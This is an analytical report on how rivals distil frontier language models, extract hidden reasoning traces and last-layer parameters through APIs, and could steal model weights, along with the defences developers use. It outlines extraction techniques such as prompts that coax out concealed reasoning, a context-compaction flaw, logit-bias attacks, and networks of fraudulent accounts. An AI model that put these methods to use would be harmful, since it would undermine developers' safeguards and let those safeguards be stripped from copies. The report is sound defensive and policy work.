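Suppose there are only three possible next words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss is then 0.90. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still have a loss of 0.80, because the teacher spreads its probability across the words, so training can lower the loss by at most 0.10. At every step, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for all three words, including the two the teacher didn't output.

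Companies that sell access through an API usually return text and keep most or all of the probabilities to themselves. The student then trains on the text alone:

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and the sum is over all tokens in the answer. This is the ordinary loss for training a model on any text. In the example, the student is now trained on one word at a time. Its loss is 0.69 if the teacher produced the first word and 1.39 if it produced either of the others, which over many samples averages 0.90 again. A distiller therefore needs more data when the probabilities are hidden, but with enough of it the student would reach the same result.

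A laboratory collects prompts in an area where its model is weak, records the teacher's answers and removes the bad ones, for example by running code to see whether it works. It then trains the student further on the remaining answers, which is called fine-tuning. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

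A student model trained only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, such as 204, has one number to predict and may simply memorise it. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, may contain hundreds of steps. The training loss counts every token, so a student trained on the trace practises choosing a method, noticing a mistake and trying something else. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint also said that raw reasoning includes the abandoned approaches and corrections that a final answer omits.

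Developers therefore tend to hide the model's raw reasoning trace and show users a summary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, describes several ways to get round this in *Adversarial Distillation*. A user can ask the model to show its steps, correct someone else's reasoning or explain how it would grade an answer. Teachers and programmers ask for the same things, so distillation is hard to spot from a single request.

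OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study that tried to measure how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI made two students from the same pretrained model. One trained on what users normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of software tools. The other also got the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then tested both on cybersecurity tasks.

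After fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning traces usually did better than the other student. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after both had further training, it led only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Hiding the reasoning seems to reduce what a rival can copy, but a rival may be able to make up part of the difference by training the student further.

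### Recovering the parameters themselves

Distillation produces a different model that behaves somewhat like the teacher. Model extraction recovers some of the teacher's parameters from its answers to queries, but so far researchers have recovered only a small part of any large model.

The best-known case is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024). A language model's last layer turns the model's internal state, a short list of numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the internal state has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for more than 1,024 prompts can therefore work out the size of the internal state. The same calculation gives the last layer's parameters, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

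At the time, OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to reconstruct the scores for all the other tokens. For less than $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, mainly by restricting how customers could combine these features.

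The last layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it has about 618 million out of 175 billion, or 0.35%. Extracting this layer could reveal a model's width to a competitor, but anyone who wants a working copy has to steal the weights.

### What developers say they have caught

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models and those of other laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of disguising what it was doing. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

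Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

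MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could watch what the company did when a new version of Claude came out. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. DeepSeek ran a much smaller campaign, but it used some requests to have Claude grade answers and others to have Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer.

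Data on this scale is cheap. If each reply were 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, 16 million replies would cost about $480,000. The training cost that RAND cited for GPT-4 was more than 160 times as much. The $480,000 estimate leaves out the cost of the prompts and of training the student model, and replies in long coding sessions may be far longer. But the laboratories may pay less than the list price, since the proxy services often use stolen cards and other customers' credentials.

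In June 2026 Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's next full account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covered seven Chinese laboratories. The table compares the two reports.

| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None listed | Over 151 million, May to July |
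| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None listed | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None listed | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None listed | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, but the amount of copying may not have grown as much. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but may have used others only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning that it had already collected. Part of the increase may also reflect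 better detection, since Anthropic has had more time to learn what to look for.

OpenAI published a case of its own on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that over two days in July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests of a kind meant to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI later connected the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI could not tell whether everyone involved was working together. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

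### The American government's accusations

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that the administration would share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

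The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, went further in an advisory that SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 8 September. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI work, not just a supplement to it.

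Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out later, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies also date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

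The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until that December, so Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to the last of these but not to any version of R1. None of the eight could have contributed to the original R1, the model that alarmed American investors and politicians. That leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one or two smaller relatives on the agencies' list as possible sources for it. Their list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI licenses for anyone to use and adapt.

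Anthropic and OpenAI have their own records of the campaigns, so these mistakes do not show that the campaigns were imaginary. But they suggest that the agencies took less care over which model trained which, and the agencies' strongest claim depends on that. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but scale shows how much a company collected and is weak evidence of how much its models improved.

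The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. At the price assumed earlier, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report would have cost $4,500 and the 12.1 million in its September report about $363,000, so including either amount would hardly change DeepSeek's total. The agencies have a better argument if they mean that DeepSeek would have had to spend far more to produce equally good data without a teacher model.

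### What the Chinese side says

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. DeepSeek's researchers had answered a narrower version of the charge in the peer review of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published a year earlier. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which would contain AI-written text.

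DeepSeek's answer covers reasoning examples for one model in early 2025, so it is consistent with everything Anthropic reported in 2026. The embassy's denial is much broader and harder to reconcile with the companies' records. Anthropic says details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and both Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse.

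People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. Mark Zuckerberg has defended distillation as part of how open-source development works, and Meta gains if others build on its open models. A laboratory can break a seller's terms without taking anything that courts would treat as property. Creating thousands of accounts with stolen cards is much harder to defend, whatever the buyer does with the answers.

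### How much ability passes to the student

Early experiments found that distillation copied less than it seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it from ChatGPT. The resulting models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

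By 2025, base models had improved and teacher models had begun to produce long reasoning traces. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each with a trace from one of Google's reasoning models. Its score on the 30 problems of a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. The examples probably showed the model how to use what it had already learned, since there were too few to have taught it much mathematics.

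DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a more direct comparison. The company trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and it scored 72.6% on the same competition. The same base model scored 47% after a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher. Learning from a stronger model clearly worked better than reinforcement learning alone, but DeepSeek owned the teacher and so had its full reasoning traces. The student was also much smaller than the teacher and had a lot of room to improve.

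Moonshot and Alibaba, by contrast, already have models close to the frontier, so a copied answer is less likely to show them something new. They also need a strong base model to begin with, and therefore the chips, data and engineers to train one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, presents distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers try to get round their shortage of computing power. Distillation mostly saves work in the reinforcement learning stage, after the base model exists. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that this stage was becoming critical to staying ahead.

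Klein also called the Chinese laboratories' gains substantial but admitted that Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic has since said that student models in its own research improved significantly with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a student model could get better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges hardly mentioned them, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has not said how large these effects were.

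People outside the companies disagree about how much distillation contributed. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that it was part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, could not rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. But other laboratories had since reproduced much of R1's method, and he thought reinforcement learning alone was probably enough to explain the results.

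The best public evidence about a particular model concerns Kimi K3. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions found a way to recover hidden reasoning from American models. They then gave K3 and other open models the first few words of some of this reasoning and had them continue it. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that on some prompts K3 wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American open model, Inkling, did not resemble Claude in this way. Two laboratories are unlikely to arrive at the same private phrasing by accident. Still, the researchers said they could not prove distillation, and K3 might have picked up the phrasing from text someone else had collected.

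Together with the records from Anthropic and OpenAI, this makes it likely that Moonshot trained on American reasoning traces, but it doesn't show how good K3 would have been without them. MiniMax's rush to the newest Claude suggests that Chinese laboratories believe distillation works, but the data costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so even a small improvement is worth buying. The experiments suggest that distillation can save a competent laboratory some of the work of training a model to reason, write code and use tools. They don't support the agencies' claim that Chinese AI is built around distillation.

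### Checking accounts and hiding the reasoning

A developer's most obvious defence is to find and ban the distillers' accounts, but these are harder to spot when requests are spread thinly. Across 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 each, which a keen programmer might use in a few weeks. OpenAI's July case averaged about four suspicious requests per user. Alibaba was less careful. At its peak it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, so each account averaged a request roughly every 100 seconds, day and night. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

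OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic now asks users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Asking everyone would stop more distillers but also drive away customers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in written testimony to the Senate in April that companies have had mixed success against misuse and have to balance preventing it against keeping access easy (Toner, 2026).

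Hiding a model's reasoning limits what the remaining accounts can collect, but only until one of them finds a way to extract it. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign.

OpenAI says it has made such attacks much less likely to succeed. In its tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, a million attempts would still yield 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used. But each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account, so an attacker would struggle to complete a million.

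New features can undo this kind of protection. OpenAI blocked the Tübingen researchers' method in August 2026, but Xint found another route to the hidden reasoning through a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, and Xint published its findings three days later. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered. Anyone who found the flaw earlier would have had little reason to report it.

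### Spoiling the data, sharing warnings and the resale market

The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could work even when a developer isn't certain enough to ban an account, but some suspects are innocent. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The company would give altered answers to 18,000 distillers and 9,800 genuine customers. A programmer among those customers could receive subtly worse code and have no way of knowing why.

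Distillers can test samples of the data for altered answers, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures. Hendrycks and colleagues counted secret tampering with a rival's training data as sabotage. A Chinese laboratory that discovered the practice, and knew that the NSA had recommended it, might also see it as sabotage rather than just a company enforcing its terms of use.

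A company that watches only its own traffic misses campaigns that spread across several providers, so OpenAI and Anthropic share warning signs with other developers and the government. This can be efficient because the Chinese laboratories share suppliers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Sharing warnings is less useful if companies protect their models unequally. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

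None of this does much about transcripts that already exist. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included transcripts from such resellers. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service behind a shell company, apparently to collect paying users' conversations. Because these prompts come from people with real problems, they lack the repetition that usually reveals a distiller. Even if the developer closes a reseller's accounts, it cannot recover the transcripts already sold.

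The most dependable defence is to keep a model away from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But the developer loses most of its possible sales, and a rival that wants such a model has more reason to try to steal the weights.

### An experiment to measure the gain

A developer could settle much of the argument about transfer by training several groups of students from the same base model. One group would learn only from the laboratory's own data. The others would get the teacher's final answers, its answers with summaries of its reasoning, or its full reasoning. The developer would train each group on several amounts of data, from perhaps 150,000 examples to 150 million, which is roughly the range of the reported campaigns. All the students would then go through the same reinforcement learning, since OpenAI's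 study suggests that further training can shrink an early advantage.

The base model should also vary in strength. If distillation greatly improves a weak student but barely improves one just behind the teacher, it helps newcomers more than Alibaba or Moonshot. The final tests should use private problems, including some in subjects the copied data didn't cover, to distinguish general ability from the narrow imitation that Gudibande and colleagues found.

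The most useful result would be the amount of extra computing that students trained without a teacher need to match the distilled ones. If it were 10% of the original amount, the American companies would be losing little more than some sales. If it were several times the original amount, distillation would be undoing a good part of what the chip controls are meant to achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to run this experiment because they own the teachers and can supply the full reasoning. They also have the most to gain from a large number, so an independent group should choose the tests and publish the results.

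## What a thief gains from the weights, and how that changes what to defend first

Distillation gives a rival a student model with some of the original model's skills. A thief who copies the weights gets the original itself, including any skills its owner has never offered to customers. A developer that is quite good at stopping distillation can therefore still be exposed to a much larger loss from weight theft.

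### Outputs, methods and weights

The table compares what a rival gains from each of the three assets.

| | Outputs | Algorithmic insights | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the rival gets** | Some skills, mostly in the areas it sampled | A better way to build models, but no model | The whole model |
| **What it still has to pay for** | A base model and further training | A full training run | Hardware to run the model |
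| **What the owner still controls** | Who may send requests, and what the model answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| **What the rival can change** | Anything in its own student | Anything in the models it builds | The model's behaviour, through further training |
| **What makes the asset lose value** | A better teacher | A better method | A better model that the rival can get without stealing |

The owner's loss of control matters as much as the completeness of the copy. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, explained that a developer cannot monitor a copy on someone else's machines and that the thief can train away its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to be careful.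 If a company finds a dangerous flaw in its model, fixing or withdrawing the model does not affect a stolen copy.

Stolen weights also make distillation much easier. The thief can read the model's full reasoning and its probabilities for every token, with no risk of an account ban. It could use this data to train a smaller model that needs less hardware.

The weights don't show how to build a successor. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects them to give little insight into research by themselves, but adds that anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the methods too. Only a group that can afford to train models benefits from those methods, but it can use them in every model it trains. RAND's study of algorithmic insights found that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory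 with methods sixteen months out of date would need about four times the leader's computing to get the same result.

### Many copies or a few

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, claims that a competitor could run a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if models come to depend on long computation for each task, a thief who used a stolen model as widely as its owner does would spend far more on running it than the owner spent on training it. Both can be right, because thieves differ in how much they would use a stolen model.

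Suppose a criminal gang needs 10 million tokens to plan and carry out an attack, and a state wants 10 trillion tokens of research and engineering work. At the price RAND gave in 2024, half a cent per thousand tokens, the gang would pay $50 and the state $50 million. If each task took a hundred times as much computing, the gang would pay $5,000 and the state $5 billion. The gang could still afford its attack, but the state might not be able to buy enough chips at any price.

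A state that stole the weights could have copies of the model write code, design experiments and analyse the results, including for its own next model. But the copies would compete with those experiments for the same chips, so a state short of chips would speed up its research less. A gang doesn't need to speed up research, and one good copy might be enough for it to find a way into a hospital's network.

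The groups that need the least hardware are the least able to break in. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Nevo describes a typical OC1 attacker as one person with a few days to spare and up to $1,000. OC3 covers major crime syndicates, which may spend up to $1 million on an attack, and employees who misuse their access. The most capable states can run a hundred OC4 operations a year, each with a budget of up to $10 million. They reserve OC5 operations, which may cost $1 billion, for their top priorities. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. If a thief valued its weights at that price, a $10 million operation would be worth trying even with a 10% chance of success.

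A gang might still get a model that a state had stolen. Banerjee suggests that other governments might pay more than $100 million for one, but doubts that stolen weights have much financial value. A state also has good reason not to sell the model. But it has to store its copy on servers that others can attack, and the NSA's loss of its hacking tools shows that even a leading intelligence agency can fail to protect its secrets.

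### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model soon falls behind its owner's latest one. Nevo thinks this matters if the worry is which country has the most capable AI, although even then a theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone cause a catastrophe can still do so after a better model appears.

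Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind closed ones, so stealing a closed model today would probably not advance China's leading companies by years. A country with no frontier developer is much further behind, but it can download an open model. In both cases, the value of a stolen model depends on how much better it is than the best model the thief could have obtained legally.

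The same comparison weakens Nevo's point about misuse. If an open model reaches the same dangerous ability a few months later, and users can remove its safeguards, the theft only made the danger arrive sooner. Defenders still lose those months, which may be all the time they had to prepare. Nevo's point is strongest if nobody openly releases an equally dangerous model.

Ord goes further and argues that securing weights could become less important. He imagines developers keeping their training runs at about the size of GPT-4's and improving models by letting them compute for longer on each task. A thief would then save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which was falling about fourfold each year as chips and methods improved. Using RAND's figure of $78 million, the saving would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two, and the thief would still have to pay for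 the longer computation on each task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ord also considers the possibility that developers use the long computation during training. A model works at length on hard problems, and the developer trains its successor to reach the same answers quickly. A thief who steals the successor's weights then gets much of the benefit of that work without paying for the computation.

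Hardware and know-how probably matter more than a single set of stolen weights that is going out of date, if the thief is a state that has few chips or is already close to the frontier. Know-how becomes a weaker reason to discount theft as models get better at AI research, because a thief then gets some of the know-how along with the model. Neither hardware nor know-how is a reason to worry much less about a gang that needs only one working copy.

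### Security or another month of research

A simple model can show how the risk of theft affects a developer's choices. Suppose that a developer is L months ahead and a rival steals its weights with probability p. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the expected lead is

(1 − p) × L

With an eight-month lead and a 60% chance of theft, the expected lead is 3.2 months if theft erases the whole lead. These numbers are invented. The table shows the expected lead in months after different choices. Its last column assumes that theft erases only half the lead, perhaps because the rival has too few chips to make full use of the model.

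| | Eight-month lead | Two-month lead | Eight-month lead, theft erases half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 3.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| **One more month of research** | 3.6 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| **Chance of theft cut to 50% at no cost** | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| **Chance of theft cut to 50%, one month of progress lost** | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

In the first column, another month of research adds 0.4 months to the expected lead, while cutting the chance of theft to 50% adds 0.8. Even if the security delays research by a month, the expected lead still grows by 0.3 months. The developer would be worse off only if the delay exceeded 1.6 months.

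With a two-month lead, research adds 0.4 months and security only 0.2. The two are equally good when the lead is four months. A developer in a close race therefore has the least to gain from protecting its weights, if it cares only about its lead. If several developers are close together, all of them may neglect security, and a rival state can choose the easiest one to steal from.

Research is also the better choice in the last column, where security that delays progress by a month leaves the developer worse off. Accounting for the thief's hardware can therefore reverse the choice between research and security. A developer that wants to justify this delay as a way to protect its lead needs a rough estimate of how many copies the likely thief could run.

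The formula also leaves out what happens after a theft. The leader continues to improve its models, so a rival that cannot build on the stolen one falls behind again. If the stolen model speeds up the rival's research, the gap may stay closed. The rival may also try to steal the next model. If three successive models each face a 60% chance of theft, the chance that none is stolen is about 6%. Cutting the risk to 50% for each model raises that only to 12.5%, so a developer that wants to keep a lead for years needs to reduce the risk much further.

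The formula also uses a fixed chance of theft, although a better model is a more tempting target. If the extra month of research raised the chance from 60% to 65%, the expected lead would fall from 3.2 months to 3.15. The formula also leaves out the harm that criminals could do with a stolen copy. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, that harm may be the best reason to protect the weights, even when the developer has no lead to lose.

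### Known leaks and thefts

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of the chance of theft, and the public record doesn't help much. The two leaks that RAND counted by 2024 both came from companies that had shared their weights freely. In 2023 Meta was giving its first LLaMA model to almost anyone who asked, and somebody put it online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded a model known as Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral had been fairly relaxed about the model, and its chief executive jokingly asked for credit. Nevo does not consider either case the kind of theft that RAND's study was about.

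Known intruders and insiders at the big American companies have taken know-how rather than weights. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from employees' discussions about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

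The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose arrest *Situational Awareness* cited as evidence of Chinese spying. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a senior job at a Chinese start-up. He later had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

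In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison for the remaining counts. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

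The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that weak security left OpenAI and Anthropic exposed to state hackers, but it did not report any theft of their weights.

### What the silence means

The lack of confirmed thefts is good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and put it online, because thousands of people would have downloaded it and compared it with the original. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a state, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that wants an advantage has good reason to keep quiet. Nevo points out that the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which reached several American government departments, had about fourteen months of access before anyone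 noticed. Ding was still working at Google about nineteen months after his first upload. Even when a company discovers an intrusion, it may not announce it, as OpenAI's case shows.

Suppose someone starts with a 30% estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model, and thinks the public would hear of such a theft one time in five. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 26%. Now suppose they also start with a 30% estimate that a criminal has put a stolen frontier model online, which the public would hear about perhaps nine times in ten. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 4%.

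Moonshot and DeepSeek probably did not have Claude's weights. Anthropic says that both companies passed their customers' requests to Claude during their distillation campaigns, which they would have had little reason to do if they could run it themselves. But this evidence is indirect. An intelligence agency might hold a copy without sharing it, or the companies might have the weights but lack the chips to serve Claude to their customers.

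The known cases may also give a misleading idea of what thieves want. Ding took documents and code that his job let him see, and OpenAI's intruder took messages from the system they had entered, so neither theft shows that know-how is worth more than weights.

### What to defend first

Most defences against distillation do nothing about a stolen copy of the model. Once the weights are on a thief's own machines, the owner cannot limit requests, ban accounts or hide the model's reasoning. These measures are still worth having against distillation.

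A developer that expects its next model to be dangerous also needs security for the weights in place before it starts training. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model so that they can recover from faults, and the last of these may be nearly as good as the finished model. Staff may then use the model internally for months before release. If the developer tightens security only at launch, a thief may already have had half a year to steal the weights, and the developer cannot get a stolen copy back.

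Training and public use expose the weights in different ways. *CloakLM* explains that training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters with tight controls. A model that serves customers may run on rented chips in shared data centres in many places, and the same file stays in use through millions of requests. A developer can limit this exposure by keeping its most capable internal model off the machines that serve the public. This has few drawbacks while the model is secret, but it becomes impossible once the developer wants to sell access on a large scale.

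A developer that cannot protect everything equally well should first protect the weights of its most dangerous model, because both a state and a gang can use them. A gang with one server can do nothing with a better training method. To a state that already has chips and engineers, the methods may be worth more than the weights in the long run, as Aschenbrenner thought in 2024. But methods are much harder to keep secret, so the same effort will probably protect the weights better.

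Chip controls still matter after a theft because they limit how many copies the thief can run, and that number falls as models use more computing for each task. Ord thinks this trend makes weights less worth guarding, but it also makes chip controls more useful against states, though they won't stop a gang that needs only a few machines.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank what would most improve AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. Hardware that protects weights and code while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for the weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI developers' security, and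 they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations. They don't list deterrence among these, so the conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the top choice.

But deterrence requires a government to detect the theft and identify who was behind it. The American government had to do both in Ding's case and still could not sustain the charge that he knowingly helped China. A state that expects to go undetected has little to fear from threats of punishment. Deterrence also works poorly against criminals, who may be hard to find and have less to lose.

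Resilience is the fallback if these measures fail. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine several emergencies, including the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign group. They warn that the loss could seriously weaken the American government's ability to respond, and recommend written plans, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. After a theft, the government could tell hospitals and power companies what the stolen model can do, and defenders could use the owner's copy to find and repair the same flaws that the thief would find with the stolen one.

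This depends on the developer noticing the theft, reporting it quickly and already knowing what its model can do. If a state steals the weights without anyone noticing, defenders get no warning. They would do better to start the repairs as soon as a developer has a dangerous model, without waiting for proof that someone else has it too.

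## How weights can be stolen and what protects them

To prevent theft, a developer has to know how thieves might reach the weights and which thieves it can hope to stop. For its 2024 study, RAND put these questions to 32 experts: six security specialists from government and six from industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, estimated how well each class could use each of 38 routes to the weights, and described five levels of protection.

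### Five classes of attacker

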